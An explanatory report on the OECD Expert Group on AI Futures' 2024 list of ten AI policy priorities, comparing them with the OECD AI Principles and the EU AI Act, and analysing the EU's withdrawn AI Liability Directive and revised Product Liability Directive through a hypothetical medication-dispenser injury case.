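# The policy priorities of the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures and what governments did about them

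## The expert group, its 2024 report and the OECD AI Principles

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich democracies, on how artificial intelligence may develop and how governments should prepare. The OECD convened the group of researchers, company staff, public officials and campaigners in July 2023. The main product of the group's first year was *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, which the OECD published on 14 November 2024. The report sets out ten possible benefits of AI, ten risks and ten priority actions for governments. The actions include clearer rules on liability (the legal duty to compensate someone for harm), bans on "red line" uses, and money for safety research.

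Governments passed AI laws both before and after that date, and some of those laws closely resemble the list. But a government could have done what the OECD asked for other reasons. Whether it acted because the OECD asked depends partly on what kind of document the 2024 report is.

### What the OECD can require of its members

The OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), allows it to take decisions that bind its members, make recommendations to them, and enter into agreements with states and other organisations. All its acts come from the Council, where each member has one vote and acts require mutual agreement. A member can abstain without blocking the others, and the act then does not apply to it. A decision binds a member only once that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. Governments therefore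 have ample opportunity to stay out of new OECD obligations they dislike.

The Council seldom uses its power to bind members and usually issues Recommendations, which have no legal force. In its guide to its legal instruments, the OECD calls Recommendations "a political commitment to the principles they contain" and expects the governments that sign up, the "Adherents", to do their best to carry them out. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) notes that no OECD instrument, binding or not, carries sanctions, and that the only pressure is peer pressure from public comparisons of countries' performance. The Convention does require members to give information to one another and to the organisation, and much of the OECD's influence comes through the surveys and comparisons that this information makes possible.

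The OECD classes the 2024 report as a policy paper, number 27 in its series OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers. A policy paper is not one of the OECD's legal instruments, which are Decisions, Recommendations, outcome documents from ministerial and similar meetings, international agreements, and other arrangements and understandings. The report's publication committed no government to anything, not even to the best efforts expected under a Recommendation.

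### The AI Principles

The OECD does have a Recommendation on AI, and it is the natural thing to measure the 2024 report against. Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019, as the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. Its contents go by the name of the AI Principles. Five of them are values for everyone who takes an active part in building or running AI systems:

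- well-being, sustainable development and growth that benefits everyone
- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which covers fairness and privacy
- openness about AI systems, so that people can understand their results
- safe, secure and robust systems
- accountability for how the systems work

The other five recommend that governments invest in AI research and development, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, shape a policy environment that works across borders, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally.

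The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an "AI system", which now covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. On 3 May 2024, six months before the expert group's report appeared, ministers made broader changes. They added passages on disinformation, misuse, and the ability of humans to override or shut down a system that behaves dangerously, and expanded the text on managing risk at every stage of a system's life, from design to retirement.

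The Principles also began with a panel of more than 50 experts, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's digital policy committee, on which governments sit, then turned the panel's work into a draft, and the Council adopted it. The Council never adopted the 2024 report, so it remains advice rather than a commitment.

Even for the Principles, it is hard to tell whether the OECD influenced countries or they already agreed with it. In a five-year review for ministers, the OECD (2024) counted 46 Adherents at the end of 2023, made up of its 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Singapore and Ukraine. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 Adherents had a national AI strategy. The OECD read these figures as evidence that countries were implementing the Principles. But governments' own contact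 points report the policies, twice a year, and almost any strategy will show some overlap when mapped onto ten broad headings. The review's firmer evidence is that the EU's 2024 AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both took their definition of an AI system from the OECD's revised one.

### The expert group and its survey

Before the expert group existed, the OECD held a small closed workshop on emerging AI risks, as part of a wider initiative on "existential" risks to the world. According to the published notes (OECD, 2023), the workshop gave officials a chance to question leading technologists about what might be coming. The expert group continued that discussion on a standing basis. The OECD counted 54 members from at least 21 countries at the group's first meeting, on 13 July 2023. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

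Three people chair the group. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Francesca Rossi leads work on AI ethics at IBM. Michael Schönstein was at the German labour ministry when the group began and moved within weeks to the Federal Chancellery, where he became head of general digital policy. Attendees at the first meeting included the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Toby Ord, staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and critics of the industry from the AI Now Institute and Access Now. Officials from the European Commission, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel also attended.

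The group was so mixed that its members were unlikely to agree on everything, and they decided at the outset to record differing views rather than force a moderate consensus. Some wanted to work towards policy recommendations, while others thought the group should first settle the values behind them. The OECD's concept note for the group already included a final report with policy recommendations, and the group followed that plan.

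The list grew out of a survey. OECD staff and the group's members drew up 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions"), and from August 2023 the members scored each one from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability. The OECD reproduced the instructions in its summary of the group's September meeting. Importance meant how much governments should focus on the item, given the size and probability of its possible effects. A score of 4 meant "somewhat important", and 10 meant the most important issue facing governments. Actionability meant how far a group of like-minded countries could make a difference to the item over the next 10 to 20 years. A score of 0 meant that governments could do nothing useful even together, and 10 meant that they were nearly certain to succeed.

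Members were to score actionability on the assumption that the political will to act existed. A high score therefore meant that they believed action would work if governments took it, not that they expected governments to do so. A low score recorded a perceived difficulty, and the item could still be urgent. An item with, say, 9 for importance and 3 for actionability fell into a category that the OECD first called "dedicated attention needed" and later "heightened attention needed". Items that scored high on both scales were "policy opportunities", and only those that scored low on both were "not high priority". Members worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low urgency and asked the OECD to explain the difference.

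Some members also suspected that people give high scores to what they already know, which might explain why AI safety scored well and why risks scored slightly higher than benefits. Others noted that the survey covered the size of AI's effects but said little about the speed of change, which determines how much time governments have to respond. The OECD also calculated the variance of the scores for each item, because an average can hide disagreement.

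From the fifth of items that scored highest for importance, OECD staff then selected those in the upper half for actionability and used them to develop scenarios of desirable and undesirable futures. In one undesirable scenario, international competition drives a race to the bottom on safety and blocks agreement on shared rules. The final list addresses this concern in its priority on competitive races. The group worked through scenarios of this kind at its November 2023 meeting.

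By June 2024 the inventory listed 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, slightly fewer than in the survey. The draft report cut each group to ten. In the OECD summary of that month's meeting, Rossi calls these the "most important" items, so importance appears to have counted for more than ease of action. The draft also reviewed what governments were already doing, so the OECD knew that work on some of its priorities had begun.

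### Whose views the report represents

The expert group sits well below the level at which the OECD makes decisions. The Council oversees committees of government delegates, and the committees oversee working parties. The Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) is the official body for AI policy and answers to the digital policy committee. The expert groups belong to a network that informally advises AIGO and the OECD's staff.

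Members of the group commented on a draft of the 2024 report, OECD staff were to work in the comments, and AIGO was then to review the text before publication. The OECD is the named author, and it describes the report as "informed by insights from the Expert Group", which is looser than calling it the group's own position. At most, this process shows that OECD staff wrote the list of ten priorities, drawing on a survey and several rounds of comment from the experts, and that government delegates were due to look it over. It would be wrong to say that some 65 experts endorsed each priority or that 38 governments promised to carry them out. *AI's potential futures*, a later post on the OECD's website, summarises the priorities under a disclaimer, applying only to the post, that its opinions are solely those of its authors.

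The group held its sixth meeting on the day of publication. According to the OECD's (2025) summary of the meeting, Schönstein said that the paper on the group's first year of work would be published and that the group would now study particular topics more closely.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bears on several of the ten priorities. It regulates AI according to the risk it poses. The Act prohibits some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems include AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that they conform to the rules before putting them on the market. Lighter rules require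 chatbot makers to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and require those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. Most other AI, such as spam filters, faces hardly any new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that can serve many different tasks. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data and, with some exceptions for open-source models, document how the model works. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations.

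### Member governments and the three tests

In judging the OECD's list, a member government means the national government of one of the OECD's 38 members, such as Germany, South Korea or the United States. California does not count, and neither does the EU, which takes part in the OECD's work without being a member. The EU can still sign up to the AI Principles, and the European Commission announced in April 2024 that it meant to do so, according to a note in the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). EU law complicates the count because it applies in 22 OECD countries and in five EU states outside the OECD. Those 22 governments helped to make the AI Act, but counting it as 22 separate national decisions would be misleading.

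Three tests help to separate what governments did from why they did it: date, match and use.

The simplest test is the date. If a government or parliament adopted a measure before 14 November 2024, the published report cannot have caused it. The EU AI Act was adopted before then, so where it matches a priority, the OECD was endorsing a course the EU had already taken. The test is slightly less reliable for measures from the second half of 2024, because the experts, some of whom worked for governments, already had the draft by then.

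A measure matches a priority only to the extent that it requires what the priority recommends. Covering the same subject is not enough. For example, a voluntary code on disclosure falls short of a priority that governments should require developers to disclose. Many matches will be partial, and even a law whose text matches a priority can have much less effect if its duties start late or nobody enforces them.

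A measure counts as using the 2024 report only if its official record, such as its recitals, impact assessment or parliamentary papers, cites the report. Citing the AI Principles does not count, because they are a separate text with a different standing. This strict test will miss some real influence, since an official who sat in the expert group could take an idea home without citing the report. Ideas could just as easily have passed from ministries to the group. A citation can also mislead, because officials may add one to support a choice they have already made. But without some trace of the report in the record, a later law that resembles it is evidence of agreement, not influence.

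## The ten priorities and what they add to the 2019 Principles

The OECD has published the ten priorities in several wordings, some firmer than others. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an OECD paper on governing fast-changing technology, lists all ten in a box, citing the 2024 report. The list below follows its order and stays close to its wording. The explanations come mainly from *AI's potential futures*, the OECD's blog post on the 2024 report.

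The OECD did not pair the priorities with its ten risks and ten benefits, so most of the pairings here are inferences from its explanations. The exceptions are competitive races and concentrated power, which appear among both the risks and the priorities.

### What each priority asks of governments

1. Establish clearer rules for AI harms, including on liability. Developers, businesses and consumers are often unsure who is responsible when an AI system causes damage, and the OECD expects clear rules to reduce that uncertainty and build trust. The priority answers the risk that governance falls behind the technology and leaves firms and the public with unclear responsibilities.

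2. Consider approaches to restrict or prevent certain "red line" uses of AI. The OECD has in mind uses that could severely infringe human rights or that are prone to misuse. Invasive surveillance, such as tracking people by facial recognition, is the clearest case among the ten risks. The priority concerns uses of AI and leaves the technology itself alone. When the expert group met in September 2023, its members seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would do harm and that more controlled release might help, according to the OECD's summary of the meeting.

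3. Require or promote disclosure of key information about some types of AI system. This means information on how developers built and tested their models. It answers the risk that opaque systems erode accountability, because nobody can correct a harmful decision without knowing how it came about. Regulators also need such information to check whether companies are obeying other rules.

4. Ensure that organisations follow risk management procedures throughout the lifecycle of AI systems that may pose a high risk. They should assess possible harms before deployment and measure performance afterwards. The corresponding risk is an accident in a critical system, which could be anything from a wrong diagnosis to a failure of the water or electricity supply.

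5. Mitigate competitive races in AI development and deployment that could limit fair competition and cause harm. Companies and countries that fear being overtaken may test too little and release too early. The OECD's main remedy is for governments to agree on global safety standards. The experts disagreed about whether treaties on nuclear weapons offer a model. One argued that the comparison soon breaks down because the harms of AI are invisible and spread through society, and others replied that radiation is invisible too.

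6. Invest in research on AI safety and trustworthiness. The fields named include alignment (making a system pursue what people intend), capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do), and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The risk is that a system pursues the wrong objective. The OECD's everyday example is a program that screens job applicants and learns to repeat past discrimination, but it also mentions possible catastrophes.

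7. Facilitate education, retraining and reskilling, both to cope with disruption in the labour market and to meet the growing need for AI skills. Job loss is not one of the ten risks. The nearest are worsening inequality and, on the list of benefits, better job quality.

8. Empower stakeholders and society to help build trust and reinforce democracy. Non-governmental organisations and communities would have a say in AI policy, watch how AI affects society, and use AI tools for public benefit. The priority responds to the threat that manipulation and disinformation pose to democracy, and it would help to bring about the benefit of better-informed and more influential citizens.

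9. Mitigate excessive concentration of power. A few companies in a few countries dominate AI research and control the computing infrastructure for the most advanced models. Some experts fear that such companies or states could turn market control into political power and, at worst, authoritarian rule. The OECD recommends fair competition, stronger regulators, publicly available technology and international co-operation.

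10. Take targeted action to advance specific benefits of AI. Governments might, for instance, offer incentives for AI that improves healthcare or helps to limit climate change. This is the only priority that is entirely about benefits.

The priorities correspond only loosely to the risks. Cyberattacks and disinformation come first and second among the risks, but no priority names either. A government that followed the priorities would have to address both through general measures such as risk management and safety research.

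### Softer and firmer versions of the list

The versions differ most on red lines and disclosure. Perset and colleagues propose that governments "consider approaches" to restricting red-line uses and "require or promote" disclosure. DataGuidance's *International*, a short news summary of the 2024 report, uses almost the same phrases. But in the blog post, the OECD writes that red-line uses "should be explicitly banned" and that developers "should be required to disclose" critical information about their models.

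The blog post's headings on red lines ("Restrict or prohibit harmful AI uses") and disclosure ("Promote transparency through disclosure") are milder than the text beneath them. The blog post also makes other priorities firmer or broader. It changes "mitigate" excessive concentration of power to "prevent", and it extends the advice on risk management to organisations deploying AI in general, where Perset and colleagues confine it to systems that may pose a high risk. In the trade press, PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape* also uses firmer language, describing the disclosure recommendation as a call for mandatory requirements, though only for certain types of system.

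The softer wording very probably comes from the 2024 report itself. Perset and colleagues and DataGuidance were writing for different readers, and it is unlikely that they would have used the same cautious verbs unless both had taken them from the report. The softer wording also has more official backing, because the OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the paper by Perset and colleagues on 13 December 2024, whereas the blog post expresses only its authors' opinions. However, the committee did not adopt the experts' priorities as policy by approving a paper that described them.

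Whether a government has acted on a priority can depend on which wording is used. A government that studied a ban on some use of AI and decided against it would have "considered approaches", which meets the softer version but plainly fails the blog post's. Similarly, a voluntary disclosure template promotes disclosure but does not require it. It is fairest to use the softer wording to decide whether a measure matches a priority, and the firmer wording to show how far the measure goes.

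Disagreement among the experts may help to explain the cautious phrase "consider approaches", which both sides could accept. At the September 2023 meeting, one expert wanted to look beyond AI regulation and thought data protection law might be the most effective way to deal with some harms. Another wanted governments to build their capacity to regulate AI specifically, and set four conditions: technical capacity with adequate budgets and authority, legal power to impose penalties, enough international co-operation to stop activity from moving elsewhere, and political support.

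### Comparison with the Principles of 2019 and 2024

The table compares each priority with the closest passages in the AI Principles. The "2019" column uses the text as it stood before May 2024. Until then, the Council had changed only the definition of an AI system. The "2024" column gives the main relevant changes in the current text.

A priority "repeats" the Principles if a government that followed them in 2019 would already have been carrying it out. It "sharpens" them if the Principles covered the subject but the priority is more specific about what to do. It "adds" to them if the Principles did not address the problem.

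| Priority | Closest passage in 2019 | Change in 2024 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | AI actors are accountable for the proper functioning of their systems | Accountability now includes traceability and risk management | Adds |
| Red lines | AI actors respect human rights and provide for human control | Safeguards against misuse; people can override or retire a harmful system | Adds |
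| Disclosure | AI actors help people to understand and challenge outcomes | Information on capabilities, limitations and, where feasible, data sources | Sharpens |
| Risk management | AI actors manage risk in every phase of the lifecycle | A longer list of risks; co-operation with suppliers and users | Sharpens |
| Competitive races | Governments encourage competition for trustworthy AI and promote global technical standards | Governments co-operate to make their rules work together | Adds |
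| Safety research | Governments consider long-term public investment in trustworthy AI | Support for open science and open-source tools | Sharpens |
| Skills | Governments support lifelong training and help displaced workers | Social protection for displaced workers | Repeats |
| Civil society | Governments work with stakeholders; the preamble calls for broad public debate | Action on disinformation and the integrity of information | Sharpens |
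| Concentrated power | Governments encourage competition, open datasets and access to digital infrastructure | An "inclusive" AI ecosystem; open-source tools | Adds |
| Targeted benefits | Everyone involved pursues good outcomes for people and the planet | Explicit mention of environmental sustainability | Sharpens |

The priorities on risk management, disclosure, research and skills all have clear antecedents in the 2019 Principles, since these subjects were already common in AI policy by then. Under the 2019 text, AI actors, meaning anyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle, were to manage risk systematically and continuously in each phase. In 2024 the Council moved this passage from the principle on safety to the one on accountability and expanded it to cover risks to labour and intellectual property rights.

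The priority narrows this advice to systems that may pose a high risk, but it would have governments make sure that the work happens. The Principles do not sort AI into categories of risk, according to *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation by the law firm White & Case.

The disclosure priority differs from the Principles mainly in who needs the information. The Principles are concerned mostly with people who use AI or are subject to its decisions, who should know when they are dealing with a machine and be able to challenge a decision that harms them. The 2024 revision widened the information that AI actors should provide, but asked for details of data and logic only "where feasible and useful". The blog post's explanation of the priority puts more weight on regulators, who need to know how a model was built and tested. The two groups may have little use for each other's information. Someone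 refused a loan, for example, may learn more from a plain explanation of the refusal than from details of the model's testing.

On research, the 2019 Principles recommended that governments "consider" public investment in "challenging technical issues". The Expert Group's priority omits "consider" and names alignment, capability evaluations and interpretability. Neither version of the Principles mentions these topics, although a government could have funded all three under the 2019 wording.

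The Principles address liability only indirectly, and neither version uses the word. Both call for AI actors to be accountable, but a company can be accountable in the sense of keeping records and answering questions without owing anything to a person its product has injured. The Principles also advise governments to review and adapt their legal frameworks, advice broad enough to cover liability reform and almost any other change in the law.

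The 2024 passage on overriding or retiring a system only superficially resembles a red line, because it applies to a particular system that causes undue harm or behaves badly. A red line rules out a whole use, even when the system works as intended. For example, if a facial recognition system tracked a country's political dissidents without error, its accuracy would strengthen the objection to it. The duty to respect human rights is a reason to forbid such a system, but the Principles contain no recommendation that governments prohibit any use of AI.

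Both versions of the Principles recommend that governments encourage competition for trustworthy AI, and the preamble expresses the hope that trustworthiness will become a "competitive parameter" that helps firms win customers. The priority on races is instead based on the concern that competition will reward whoever spends least on safety. That concern is new, but part of the proposed remedy, global technical standards, was already recommended in the 2019 text.

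Concentrated power is the least clear-cut of the four additions. The Principles never describe it as a danger in its own right, but they already recommend measures that would reduce it, such as open datasets and wide access to digital infrastructure. They also ask governments to pay special attention to small and medium-sized firms. The 2024 report added the political possibility that firms or states with control of AI could use it to dominate others.

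The ten priorities are a selection of urgent tasks and could not replace the Principles, because they leave out much of what the Principles cover. They have no separate item on controlled environments for testing new systems, trusted arrangements for sharing data, or comparable statistics about AI. The Principles treat fairness and privacy as values in their own right, while the 2024 report's summary lists cover them mainly through the risks of surveillance and inequality.

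### From shared values to tasks for governments

The priorities also differ from the Principles in whom they address. The Principles call on everyone involved with AI to put five values into practice. A company can follow many of them without any new law, by explaining its decisions and keeping good records. The ten priorities in the 2024 report are tasks for governments, including ensuring that companies manage risk as the Principles ask.

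The contrast is weaker for the other half of the Principles, the five recommendations on national policy and international co-operation. These have addressed governments since 2019, which is why the priorities on research and skills seem familiar. But the recommendations leave governments a lot of discretion. Governments should "consider", "promote", "encourage" and act "as appropriate", and White & Case notes that the text does not specify how they should regulate. The priorities are more specific about the problem to solve, even where they are also cautiously worded.

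The 2024 report is more specific than the Principles but has less formal authority, because governments have committed themselves to the Principles and the report has no signatories.

The current text of the Principles also instructs the Digital Policy Committee to report to the Council on how governments are implementing them. The committee must do so within five years of the latest revision, by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. The ten priorities come from a policy paper, which carries no such duty, so nobody at the OECD has to report on whether governments acted on them.

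The 2024 report and the May 2024 revision of the Principles were prepared at almost the same time, but the revision did not add liability rules, prohibited uses, restraint of AI races or limits on concentrated power. The most likely explanation is that Council members had to agree on the revised Principles, and bans and liability rules divide governments far more than a general call for safety does. OECD staff could include these subjects in an advisory report without that kind of agreement. On this explanation, the four additions are where the report was freest to go beyond what governments had accepted and where it had the least official backing.

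### The report's analysis of gaps

The 2024 report also reviewed "existing public policy and governance efforts and remaining gaps", according to the OECD's abstract. White & Case says the report found that initiatives already under way were making progress but that more concrete action was needed. PPC Land puts this more strongly, saying that the report treated the EU AI Act, national AI strategies and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as signs of momentum, but that the experts considered current efforts insufficient for the scale of the problem.

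The blog post is more definite that governments need to get better at thinking ahead. It recommends further investment in foresight, the structured study of several possible futures, so that officials can act before a harmful trend becomes hard to reverse. Governments already had some ways to do this, including the OECD's own Government Foresight Community, but the report found that they needed more. The blog post also suggests that policymakers should think harder about a future in which very advanced AI displaces so much labour that it changes overall wages and employment.

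This analysis sets a baseline for judging later events, because a law passed in an area where governments had already begun to act may only continue earlier work. The general finding that governments should do more is hard to test, because almost any new measure would count as progress and almost any remaining problem as a gap. White & Case doubted that the OECD's appeals would be enough to keep national approaches to AI regulation from diverging.

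### Skills, civil society and targeted benefits

The priorities on skills, civil society and targeted benefits are the least controversial of the ten. Most governments have some programme that fits them, but it is hard to decide how much credit a programme deserves.

In April 2025, after the report appeared, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI skills, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth". It set up a White House task force on AI education and told the Labor Department to expand apprenticeships related to AI. The order fits the part of the priority about the growing need for AI skills. It deals chiefly with pupils, teachers and people entering the workforce, so it does much less for older workers whose jobs disappear. The Principles go further than the priority on this point. Since 2019 they have recommended support for displaced workers as well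 as training, and the 2024 revision added social protection.

Retraining helps if AI destroys some jobs and creates others that people can learn to do. But the blog post also describes a more extreme future that the OECD wants governments to consider, in which AI systems replace human labour across much of the economy. There might then be too few jobs to retrain for, and governments would need policies on income and taxation, which the priority does not mention.

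As an example of AI in public participation, Perset and colleagues describe Chatico, a virtual agent in Colombia that gives citizens an official channel for communicating with government and taking part in its decisions. It is part of the city of Bogotá's open-government programme, so it is not strictly the work of a member government. Chatico was already in service when the committee approved their paper, a month after the 2024 report came out, so the report is very unlikely to have prompted it.

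Whether a tool of this kind empowers anyone depends on what officials do with the answers. Perset and colleagues distinguish between informing people, consulting them and working with them on a shared solution. When a government consults, it normally keeps the final decision. They say consultation is worthwhile only when citizens can still influence the outcome, leaders are willing to consider what they hear, and there is enough time and money to do it properly. They also warn that AI tools may give out poor information or exclude people who are uncomfortable with technology.

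Chatico meets at most part of the priority. It gives residents another way to reach officials, but the OECD also wants civil society to monitor the effects of AI and press for its responsible use. To do that, organisations need money, access to information and a place in policymaking, and a chatbot provides none of these. The priority on disclosure may help them more, because outsiders cannot scrutinise systems they know nothing about.

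The OECD gives healthcare as its example of targeted benefits. In June 2023, the British government announced a £21 million fund to help hospitals in England adopt AI tools for diagnosis, such as software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. The fund closely matches the priority, since it pays for a particular use of AI to secure a particular benefit, but it was announced well before the report and so cannot be a result of it.

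This priority is so broad that almost any public spending on useful AI would satisfy it. The ten benefits range from scientific progress and economic growth to better public institutions. The OECD set no minimum amount and did not ask governments to show that anyone was better off as a result. Under a more demanding reading, a government would have to choose a benefit that the market was unlikely to deliver on its own, pay for it, and measure whether it had occurred.

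## The EU's withdrawn AI liability directive and its new product liability law

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives on compensation that bear on the OECD's first priority, clearer rules for AI harms. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue a company whose carelessness led an AI system to do damage, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which became law in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, even if no one was careless. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so its effect depends on 27 national parliaments.

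### Why compensation for AI injuries is hard to win

Under fault-based liability, a victim must show that somebody acted carelessly or meant to do harm, and that this conduct caused the damage. Under strict liability, also called no-fault liability, a company pays because it was responsible for the thing that did the damage, such as a defective product, whether or not it was careless. The victim still has to prove the damage and its cause.

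An invented case shows where AI makes this difficult. A 74-year-old woman has a machine at home that dispenses her tablets. An AI agent, a program that can take actions by itself, sets the times and doses from her prescription and blood-pressure readings. The manufacturer built the agent on another developer's general-purpose model, and a home-care firm runs it for her. Soon after an update, the agent releases a double dose, and she faints and breaks her hip.

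Under ordinary fault law, she can easily prove the broken hip, and she can probably prove that the double dose made her faint. It is much harder to connect the dose to anyone's carelessness. The manufacturer may have tested the update too little, the home-care firm may have ignored a warning, or the developer may have trained the model on poor data. She has to choose whom to sue and show that that company's mistake led the agent to release the double dose. The companies hold the logs and test records that might show who was at fault.

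The Commission gave much the same diagnosis in the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the AI Liability Directive, an updated version of which was issued in 2024 by the Council of the EU, the body of member states' ministers. AI systems can be opaque, complex and autonomous, and many people are usually involved in building and running them. The EU AI Act only partly fills the gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to keep documentation and logs, but gives an injured person no right to see them. Authorities can penalise a company that breaks the Act, but the victim receives nothing from the penalty.

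### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The proposal kept fault-based liability and would have given claimants two kinds of help.

The first was access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. The woman would have had to ask the company for its records. If it refused, she could have gone to court, even before suing for damages, provided she presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The judge could then have ordered the company to hand over what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The Commission expected early disclosure to discourage hopeless lawsuits and help good ones. If she had already sued and the company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

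The second was a presumption about causation. A chain of two links runs from a company's mistake to an injury: the mistake affects what the AI system does, and what the system does causes the damage. The proposal would have let the court presume the first link. The victim still had to prove the second, and two further conditions applied:

- The company had breached a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage.
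- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output.

Using a system outside its operating limits could have met both conditions if the damage happened outside those limits, but failing to file paperwork with a regulator could not have.

If the AI Act classed the agent as high-risk, the woman would have had to show that the dispenser's manufacturer had breached certain requirements of the Act before she could use the presumption against it. These requirements covered the quality of training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of problems. Against the home-care firm, it would have been enough to show that the firm had failed to follow the instructions or to monitor the system. Either company could have rebutted the presumption by showing that its breach could not have caused the double dose. It could also have avoided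 the presumption by showing that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove her case without it. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found proof excessively difficult.

The proposal did not cover cases where AI gave advice and a person acted on it. If a nurse had read the agent's recommendation and handed over the double dose, the woman would have had to rely on ordinary fault law. The Commission reasoned that a human decision can be traced in the usual way. That reasoning is less convincing when the person has few ways to check the advice.

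The proposed directive also did not impose strict liability. The European Parliament had called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020, and respondents to the Commission's consultations, except larger businesses, generally preferred it too. The Commission planned to review the question five years after the directive took effect in national law. It said that the AI products most likely to endanger the general public were not yet widely available.

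### Why the Commission withdrew it

The directive progressed slowly from the start. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, discussions stopped until the AI Act was finished, then resumed when the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. That September, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended a broader law that would include general-purpose AI. It also proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and cover liability for software in general.

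On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach to regulating AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Members of the European Parliament had disagreed in December 2024 about whether the EU needed common rules of this kind. According to the law firm Wiggin, the passage of the AI Act and the new product liability law had also led people to ask whether a third law was necessary.

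Poland, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing work on the proposal, but Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May and urged colleagues to reject it. Some lawmakers and member states tried to save it (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025), but at the end of July a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission would not reverse its decision. The formal notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

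Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also justified the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. The Commission had originally argued the opposite, that without a directive each country would adapt its own law and businesses would face differing rules. Virkkunen had a point, because the proposal set only a minimum and allowed countries to keep rules more favourable to victims. But withdrawing it removed that minimum and left the national differences in place. If fragmentation was the main worry, the regulation that Parliament's study recommended would have addressed it better.

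Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". Industry representatives welcomed the withdrawal as a chance to tidy up overlapping AI rules, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The Commission said it would assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach.

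### Software as a product

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but the old directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) establishes that software is a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as an online service, and that a company that provides an AI system is its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

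A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the product's users, any ability of the product to keep learning after its sale, and its foreseeable use, including some foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that results, and listing every possible danger in the instructions does not make an unsafe product safe.

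For the woman with the broken hip, the question is therefore whether the dispenser was as safe as people can expect such a device to be. She does not have to show that anyone tested the update carelessly. She must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes each step easier than it would be under fault law. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that a layperson can understand. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

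- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, for example because it lacks a legally required logging function.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A dispenser releasing twice the prescribed dose seems to be an obvious malfunction, like the directive's example of a glass bottle that explodes. If so, the woman could establish a defect without an inquiry into how the agent works. The court must then presume that the defect caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

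The manufacturer might reply that the agent responded sensibly to her blood-pressure readings and that the dose was not a malfunction. The woman could then rely on a rule for technically complex cases. If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The manufacturer can contest all of this and rebut any of the presumptions, so she still bears the burden of proof, though a lighter one.

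The directive also makes it easier to choose which company to sue. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defective components as well as its own work, so the woman can sue it without knowing whether the agent or the underlying model went wrong. If the model was defective, she can also claim the full amount from its developer. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

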